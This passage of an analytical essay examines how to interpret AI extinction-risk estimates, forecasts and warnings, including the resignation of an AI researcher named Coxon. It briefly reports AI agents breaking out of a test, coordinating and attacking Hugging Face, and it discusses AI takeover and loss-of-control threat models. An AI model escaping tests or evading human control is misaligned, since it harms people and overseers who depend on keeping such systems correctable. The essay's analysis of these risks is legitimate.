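|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Outlook India |
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | Within three decades | 10–20% | NDTV |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |
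| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
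| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% and 0.38% (medians) | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |

### How the event and the deadline change the number

The panel's experts put the probability of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 62 percent. They put the probability that a tenth of humanity would die by then at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. A headline writer could accurately quote any of these three figures.

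A single person's beliefs can yield equally different numbers. In the discussion under the survey of AI safety leaders, the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill half of all living people on average and would lead to extinction a quarter of the time. Greenblatt allowed up to 300 years after the takeover for extinction to happen. Together, these estimates imply a chance of extinction of 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9 percent. Somebody could report this view as "a one-in-three chance of AI takeover" or "a 9 percent chance of extinction", and readers could mistake the two reports for the views of a pessimist and a moderate.

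The deadline attached to a probability is easier to overlook. Hubinger's 10 percent covers ten years, while Hinton's earlier 10 to 20 percent covered thirty. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's range would amount to 3 to 7 percent per decade, and Hubinger's 10 percent would grow to 27 percent over three decades. These conversions are rough, because neither of them thinks the risk is constant. In September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Coxon's claim, which concerned the next ten years, and he said that 10 percent seemed reasonable. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, Hinton also said that the danger might be a decade away or less, though he had once expected it in 30 to 50 years. Anyone who compared only the percentages would miss that his estimate of the risk over the next decade had risen from roughly 3 to 7 percent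 to about 10 percent.

Coverage of the study of 272 experts shows how leaving out part of the definition of a catastrophe can mislead readers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by putting the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would either become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm that might kill millions. But the experts were also counting financial losses above $100 billion and civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an equally costly AI disaster would have counted. Another Axios article on the same study gave the thresholds for both deaths and damage, and reported that the figure fell to 12 percent if governments and companies took sensible precautions.

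Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that their experts were risk specialists with no record as forecasters. Some had volunteered, and all rated only the risks they knew about, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the figures. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and these chances add up to at least 180 percent. The risks overlap, since one AI-assisted attack could count under several headings.

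Comparing two surveys can reveal a problem that neither shows alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if the smaller disaster happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62 percent gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031. Almost any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet the panel's definition, so such an event ought to be less likely than the panel's. Yet the panel's 272 experts gave 21.5 percent by 2030 for just one of their 24 risks. They may have been counting intangible harms, or losses that build up over several years. They may also have been more worried than the institute's experts.

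Professional forecasters also misstate what their figures mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented a 23 percent figure as a probability, but the question had asked panelists to predict what other panelists would later conclude. The institute corrected the error after a reader complained.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To measure calibration, a researcher collects many forecasts, groups them by probability, and checks how often the events in each group happened. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

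The Brier score penalises that kind of laziness. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and the lazy weather forecaster averages 0.21. Even this score means little without a comparison, because some questions are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, on which a perfect record is unimpressive.

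Suppose one person gives a 1 percent chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 10 percent, and nothing happens. The first scores 0.01², or 0.0001, and the second scores 0.1², or 0.01, a gap of less than a hundredth of the scale. A listener who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the lower figure by only 52 to 48.

With enough repetitions, the score would distinguish the two forecasters. If the true chance of extinction were 10 percent and we could run the decade a hundred times, with ten extinctions, the person who said 10 percent would average 0.090, better than the other's 0.098. But there is only one decade, and after an extinction nobody would be left to work out the scores. So whenever the forecasts can be scored, the lowest one gets the best score, and a forecast of exactly zero gets a perfect score.

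Hinton no longer presents the figure as something to check for accuracy. Jensen Huang had complained that it was based on neither science nor research. In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that it was a way to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Hinton said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

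Huang is right that no record of past extinctions supports the number, but a low number would lack that support too. Hinton's defence also has a problem, because people who hear "10 to 20 percent" will treat it as a probability, and Hinton encourages this with the car example. If Hinton means only that the risk is serious, "serious" would be more accurate. Hinton also told *Newsnight* that 1 percent would be a silly estimate, which is hard to reconcile with saying in the same interview that nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

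### Nearer predictions, reasons and changes of mind

People who forecast extinction usually make other forecasts that we can score. One purpose of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether accuracy on near events is evidence of accuracy on distant ones. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they forecast alone, debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then debated again in mixed groups, revising their forecasts along the way.

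By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores for that question are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups made the opposite error on green hydrogen and carbon capture, expecting far more progress than there was.

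*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier experiment. Jacob Steinhardt found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on a mathematics benchmark between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the machine learning researchers had corrected for this, but the superforecasters had not.

The tournament's data don't suggest that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of long-term risk. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended current trends. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also points out that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems, so skill at them may not carry over.

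A failed short-term prediction can still discredit a particular reason for an estimate of extinction risk. If someone gave a low risk because they thought AI would improve slowly, the Olympiad result removes some of the support for their estimate. The result doesn't weaken an estimate that was low because killing every human being is very difficult. The panel gave separate figures for slow and rapid progress, so a reader who now expects rapid progress can use the higher figures given for that case.

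Checking an estimate therefore means asking for the reasons behind it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down hundreds of arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They differed on how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single podcast and the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Even so, such frequent omissions are a good reason to ask speakers for their missing premises.

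Some of those premises can be checked now. Hubinger's estimate rests partly on the claim that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. The company could refute that by publishing a plan, and outside researchers could judge whether it would work. Recoverable failures also provide evidence, since each one shows how quickly a developer noticed the problem, what stopped the damage and whether the fix lasted.

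Changes in a forecaster's estimates are also informative. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland contributed to *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, during 2025 they moved their expected dates for human-level AI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move in each direction, because nobody can know in advance which way the next piece of evidence will point. If they expect to raise an estimate next year, they should raise it today. The reversal therefore doesn't prove, as critics may think, that the dates are arbitrary.

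A long drift in one direction is more suspicious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that 264 people gave nine months apart about how much AI would matter by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity ranks 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, ending close to where the experts had started, as one would expect if the superforecasters had been underestimating AI and were catching up.

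In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May the evaluator METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours 6 minutes. So most of the progress that the panel had forecast for the year was measured before the survey closed.

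### When a small probability justifies a precaution

People can decide whether to take a precaution without knowing the exact probability of catastrophe, as long as they know whether it is above or below a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C divided by L.

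If the precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 1 percent. Now suppose that someone issues a hundred warnings, each correctly stating a 5 percent chance, and people take the precaution each time. They spend 100 and avoid about five losses worth 500. Ninety-five of the warnings prove to be false alarms, and people are still 400 better off for having heeded them all. (This leaves out any harm that false alarms do to trust.)

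Some security professionals already reason this way about AI. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents to a survey on AI and national security put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they had set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Respondents who gave that answer could have had quite different probabilities in mind.

The rule also shows that Hinton's car comparison leaves out what people would give up by taking the precaution. So does a similar comparison in Axios, which imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the company's next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Almost anyone would refuse to board, but they would lose very little by refusing a flight. Giving up advanced AI might mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. People who hear only the probability and the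 loss can assume that the precaution requires almost no sacrifice.

The usual objection is that the rule gives absurd results when the loss is enormous. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and a $1 trillion precaution would be worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 8,000. If we also count everyone who might have been born later, the threshold falls almost to zero, and anyone could justify any demand by inventing a terrible enough disaster.

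The best reply is that L is the loss the precaution prevents, which may be much less than the whole loss. If spending $1 trillion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it prevents an expected loss of only $8 billion. Anyone warning of a disaster therefore has to show that a proposed measure would work, however bad the disaster would be.

Precautions can also cause enormous losses. A pause that only careful companies observe could put careless ones in the lead, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that a future dictator could use. When the possible losses are enormous on both sides, their size alone can't settle which policy is better, so people have to compare how much each policy changes the probabilities. An AI enthusiast who argues that no risk should stop AI because it could cure all disease makes the same mistake of considering only the size of an outcome,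 in this case a benefit.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities that have no evidence behind them, since nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. But it is hard to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. Engineers design some dams to survive floods expected once in 10,000 years, and few people consider this excessive.

None of this is a strong reply to someone with good grounds for saying 10 percent, which isn't a small probability. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about thirty times the 1-in-8,000 threshold. By these figures, spending $1 trillion would be worthwhile if it removed a thirtieth of that risk. A critic who accepts the superforecasters' estimate can still oppose a particular precaution, but has to argue that it would fail or do more harm than good, not just that extinction is unlikely.

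### The record of earlier warnings

The most cited false alarm in AI concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts, so it released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of about the same size. OpenAI reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

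OpenAI's warning was a poor prediction about GPT-2. No wave of abuse followed, and the model was of little use for propaganda because it often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. But people now use far better models for fraud and propaganda, so the warning was a good prediction about the technology. Those uses take up much of Anthropic's September 2026 report. OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and both its defenders and its critics can claim to have been right.

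OpenAI presented its decision more fairly than its reputation suggests. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that others could reproduce the model. Much of the press reduced this to a claim that the AI was too dangerous to release. The delay was also defensible under the cost-loss rule, because researchers went nine months without a model that few people needed urgently. We can't credit the staged release with much of the lack of abuse, though, since little abuse followed the full release either.

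Warnings about the 2024 elections more clearly overstated the danger. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure excludes whatever the fact-checkers missed, but it is far below what people had feared.

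In April 2025, OpenAI warned that its models would soon reach its "high" level of biological risk. The warning came true that July, when OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. This was a weak test of the prediction because OpenAI also judged the result, and it said at the time that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

Hinton has been wrong in both directions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals are still hiring them. That supports Huang's complaint about Hinton's predictions. But Hinton had also believed that general AI was decades away, and when he left Google in 2023 he admitted that this estimate was too long. In the Guardian interview, he pointed out that AI agents breaking out of a test, communicating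 with one another and attacking Hugging Face would have seemed pure fantasy a few years ago. That counts in favour of people who had warned of such behaviour, though few of them had given a date. It is much weaker evidence about extinction.

Many well-known warnings make no prediction that can be scored. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", which specifies no event or deadline. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That was a claim about how the company was behaving, so investigators could have checked it without waiting for a disaster.

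The 2023 letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction gave no probabilities or dates, and neither do most assurances that the danger is overblown. By contrast, the panel's experts implied a chance of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035 that AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. On either date, people will be able to check whether such a disaster has happened.

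## Weighing the speaker's interests

When nobody can check a forecast yet, people tend to judge the forecaster. In arguments about AI, they mostly ask who profits from the fear. A speaker's interest affects how far to trust the parts of a warning that only the speaker can check, though it doesn't make the warning false.

### Two charges against AI companies

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark recalled seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find real creatures. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

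Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its advantage. In Sacks's version, a rich company frightens legislators into passing rules that start-ups can't afford to follow. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 50 percent for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

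The other charge is that fear is a form of advertising, since a product that could end the world is presumably also capable of useful work. The BBC ran an article in April 2026 under the headline "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". After Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, The Daily Wire combined the two charges. It asked, reasonably, why a company about to sell shares would tell everyone that its product might kill them. Its answer was that the resignation was "an op", because talk of danger makes the product look powerful and the panic leads to regulation that could eliminate competitors. But it also wrote that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously whatever the motive, which many people who repeat the charge won't concede.

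Other critics accuse the companies of trying to avoid regulation. Angela Rasmussen thinks they talk about bioweapons to evade it. The Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a summary of a post that accuses Anthropic's leaders of "lobbying to kill and water down regulation". Newport argues that the companies are "acting outside market interest", probably because of an unsettling ideology. If so, their warnings would be neither a sales pitch nor a plot against start-ups.

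A company could be guilty of both seeking and evading regulation, because it can seek one rule and resist another. For instance, it might ask for government testing of models but fight a law making it liable for harm they cause. A critic's claim that a company "wants regulation" or "fears regulation" can't be checked unless the critic says which rule.

### Evidence that would support each charge

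The best evidence of regulatory capture is in the rules a company supports, which show who has to comply, what compliance costs and whether small companies are exempt. Dario Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that a California law Anthropic had backed spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed the law to crush start-ups, though it doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted to hamper large rivals. Clark's essay also urged the public to force AI companies to publish data about their products' effects and failures, which would burden Anthropic as much as any other AI company.

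To show that a company is evading regulation, a critic needs evidence from the company's letters to legislators, the amendments it requested and its spending on lobbying. A company that praises regulation in interviews and then tries to remove the penalties from every bill deserves the accusation.

An advertising motive is harder to prove without internal documents, but if warnings were mainly advertising, companies would publish many that make their products look impressive and few that embarrass them. "Our model is too good at hacking to release" could help sales. Anthropic's admission that its filters let a scientist draft an orthopoxvirus grant application in an hour seems unlikely to. Axios also reported in September that the AI companies were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and feared losing control of the politics, which would be odd if the warnings were a successful advertising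 campaign. Still, a message that repels the public might impress investors, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the warnings came just as AI companies were about to offer shares to the public.

Sincere and selfish people can also want the same rule. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. The bootleggers' motive doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

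### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, then 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. On the evening of 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which NDTV quotes almost in full. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and accused them of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

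In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company should not take such a gamble, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work.

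Much of this is testimony about what colleagues think, which an insider is well placed to give. The Daily Wire described Coxon as "sounding the alarm about how AI is going to destroy all of humanity", which turns a reported belief that AI could do this into a prediction that it will. Coxon did go further in interviews, telling TIME that models escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted (reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

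The thread gives no probability and doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. The Daily Wire was right to complain about the missing explanation. Coxon gave TIME the first part of one, saying that AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems speed it up further, and nobody can control the systems that result. That still doesn't explain how the loss of control would lead to extinction.

Coxon was also not a whistleblower in the usual sense, although many headlines used the word. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave, and the developments he cited, such as AI's recent results in mathematics and the Hugging Face breach, were already public. So the thread gave outsiders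 new information about what insiders said to one another, but little new evidence about the technology.

Honigsbaum, not Coxon, likened the September warnings to the gain-of-function dispute, ten days after Coxon's thread. Coxon's posts don't compare AI with viruses or laboratories, but he did write that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI above enhancing viruses and building nuclear weapons. He gave no reason for this ranking. He came closest to biology when he told TIME that "doomer" was an insane word, given that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which mentions pandemics.

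### Who agreed and who objected

Several colleagues supported Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger agreed with him and gave the estimate of over 10 percent. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a milder statement, calling for "extreme caution".

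The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But the day before, Amodei had published an essay arguing that companies should control the pace of AI development without halting it. He and Jacob agreed about the danger but not about whether a private company should manage it.

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes one of the objectors, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months. TechSpot reported that he moved there in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Either way it was a short stay, which the thread obscured with its phrase about three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Bremmer's remark is misleading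 too, because it leaves out about three years of the same work at OpenAI.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes". The journalist Taylor Lorenz called the thread "sanctimonious doomer posting". Neither of the last two phrases contains any information about AI.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more serious objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon is sincere and technically skilled, but disputes the story that he was a programmer who became frightened by his own work. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme funded by major donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries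 to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Goertzel concludes that Coxon already held these views when he joined the industry.

If that is right, we can infer less from the resignation about what Coxon saw inside the companies, because he might have reached the same conclusion without working there. But the evidence for it is weak. Goertzel describes the scholarship figure as "online gossip", and a fellowship and a grant show that Coxon was interested in the subject, but not that he had a settled belief that AI would kill everyone. He then spent three years making models more capable, which he told TIME he regrets.

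Others alleged that the episode was coordinated. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The Daily Wire reported that people from three AI policy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The timing shows that Coxon planned the announcement with at least one newspaper, which is common. The grants don't show that Anthropic arranged it, since Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. A company that staged a resignation to help itself would also probably not have the employee accuse it of gambling with people's lives and suggest a ban on its main activity.

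### What the resignation cost

A costly signal is an action that most people wouldn't take unless they meant it, because they would lose too much. The statement "this is not a marketing stunt" is almost worthless as evidence, since someone carrying out a marketing stunt could write it too. Giving up money is better evidence. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios that he left two months short of that and "no longer [had] anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

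He kept his shares in OpenAI, though, and nobody has published how much either holding was worth. He also gained an enormous audience for the work he told TIME he hopes to do next, explaining to the public what a world with advanced AI will look like. Coxon's sacrifice was only partial, but it makes it unlikely that he was advertising for Anthropic. He probably wasn't advertising for OpenAI either, since he described its staff as less aware of the stakes.

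A person can also speak against their own interest without resigning. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he wrote that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence, an awkward thing to tell people who might soon buy its shares. How much a speaker risks with such a statement depends on the employer. Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly and that OpenAI was more guarded. If so, a frank warning from someone at OpenAI probably takes more courage and should count for somewhat more.

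All of this is evidence that the speakers believe what they say, but people have given up far more than unvested shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### How far a warning should change an estimate

A listener can work out the effect of a speaker's interests with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability after new evidence. A warning's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

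Suppose ten of 100 possible dangers are real, so a listener starts with a 10 percent estimate for each. An insider with nothing to gain warns about 60 percent of the real dangers and 20 percent of the others, so a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. The insider therefore gives six justified warnings and 18 mistaken ones, and a listener who hears a warning should raise the estimate to 6 in 24, or 25 percent.

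Now suppose the speaker is a company that profits from alarm. It also warns about 60 percent of the real dangers, but about 50 percent of the others as well, which gives six justified warnings and 45 mistaken ones. The estimate rises only to 6 in 51, or about 12 percent, because the company is 1.2 times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't.

The estimate does not fall below 10 percent in either case. Exposing a selfish motive only removes a reason to believe in the danger, though many people who expose one wrongly conclude that the danger is imaginary. A company's warnings would be evidence of safety only if the company warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. The listener can also still judge any evidence the company published on its merits.

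Listeners can easily give too much weight to agreement among insiders. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton each gave a warning. If each warning were three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and the four had reached their views independently, a listener who put the probability of danger at 10 percent would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, and raise the estimate to 90 percent. But the four worked at the same company, had access to much of the same evidence, and could talk to one another. If they all relied on the same facts and arguments, their warnings together would count for little more than one, and the estimate would stay near 25 percent, where a single warning would put it.

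These ratios are invented, and a listener has to choose their own. For the claim that people at Anthropic privately fear extinction, a high ratio seems right, since Coxon was there to hear them and current employees confirmed it. For the claim that extinction is likely, the ratio should be much closer to 1. Coxon's reasons were mostly public already, and a listener who had already accounted for the Hugging Face breach should not count it again just because it alarmed Coxon too.

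### Why 169 million views are not evidence

The number of views a warning gets doesn't show how strong the warning is. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Yet Leike had led safety research at OpenAI and Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, while Axios described Coxon as a "low-level" employee.

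In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can spread without new evidence, a process they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. As people repeat a fear, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. Some join in because they treat what others say as information, and others because they don't want to seem callous or out of step.

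Suppose two people share a warning after thinking it over. A third has doubts, but reasons that two careful people are more likely to be right than one, and shares it too. A fourth sees three endorsements and does the same, without knowing that the third person had doubts. After a million shares, the crowd may know no more than the first two people did. Lichtenberg points out that such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the crowd is not evidence against Coxon either.

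Coxon's post may have spread widely for several reasons. Lichtenberg emphasises public anger over data centres, citing polls in which 71 percent or more opposed having one nearby. Fortune (2026) points to anxiety after the Hugging Face breach and to Hubinger's quick agreement. In paddo's view, the agreement mattered most because it turned one person's claim into a disclosure about what a company's own researchers believed. That disclosure would have been just as informative if only a thousand people had read it.

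The Daily Wire made a similar mistake from the other side. It noted Elon Musk's remark that no new account with so little activity had ever been so successful, and concluded that "some very powerful people" had wanted the post to spread. But viral spread often begins with something trivial, such as who happens to share a post in its first hour, so extraordinary reach is poor evidence of either a conspiracy or danger.

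### The interests of people who dismiss the danger

Sacks, who made the accusation, is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists can lose money when regulation slows the companies they invest in. Jensen Huang, who complained of too much alarm, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers and would sell fewer if they slowed down. Clark's essay included a countercharge that some people were spending heavily to convince the public that AI was only a tool.

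In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Each donation is consistent with both sincere belief and commercial interest, so neither is much evidence of how dangerous AI is. Brockman's donation does lend some support to the charge of evasion, because OpenAI has also asked governments to regulate AI.

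Smaller interests are easier to miss. *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026) opens by offering $70-a-year subscriptions to a newsletter that includes a "Hater's Guide" to the AI bubble. The newsletter's readers would presumably prefer to hear that AI is going badly. Goertzel leads an organisation trying to build human-level AI, which Coxon wants to slow down.

Scientists who defend their own field are the hardest case, because their interest and their expertise come from the same work. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems for protein design. Like Katelyn Jetelina, Wilke thinks a virus is unlikely to be both highly lethal and highly contagious. Few people are better qualified to judge this, but limits on AI in biology would also affect him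 more than most. Rasmussen, a virologist, is in a similar position. Ignoring such people would leave the subject to those who know less about it, so a listener has to examine the argument itself and ask Wilke, for example, why smallpox was both highly lethal and highly contagious.

The arithmetic works the same way for reassurance. Suppose an investor calls 90 percent of unreal dangers overblown, and 80 percent of real ones. Out of 100 possible dangers, ten of them real, the investor gives 81 correct reassurances and eight false ones. A listener who put the chance that a danger was real at 10 percent should lower it only to 8 in 89, or about 9 percent, after hearing the investor call it overblown.

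Reassurance deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would have gained by raising alarm. The researchers who ran the 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices would have attracted far more attention if they had found that AI turned amateurs into virologists. They reported that AI made no clear difference to whether the novices completed the core tasks. That result is more persuasive from them than it would be from a company that sells AI to biologists.

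## How warnings and comparisons change what people believe

Critics who accuse AI companies of fearmongering usually assume that frightening messages work. Experiments suggest that people who read about the dangers of AI do become more worried, at least for a few minutes. Small changes in wording have much less effect, and researchers disagree about how much a comparison adds.

### What one frightening text can do

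Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed US residents before and after they read a packet of published writing about AI. The analysis included the 815 of 900 participants who passed a reading test. Of these, 97 read a packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers. One excerpt suggested that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and called for immediate action.

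After reading this packet, people saw AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about testing were 37 times as likely if the packet had changed people's views as if it hadn't, and the answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely. This is strong evidence that opinions changed, but Bayes factors don't measure the size of the change.

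The evidence favoured little or no change in how much people blamed users and developers for harm. It was inconclusive about any change in people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which a packet like this might be expected to affect most.

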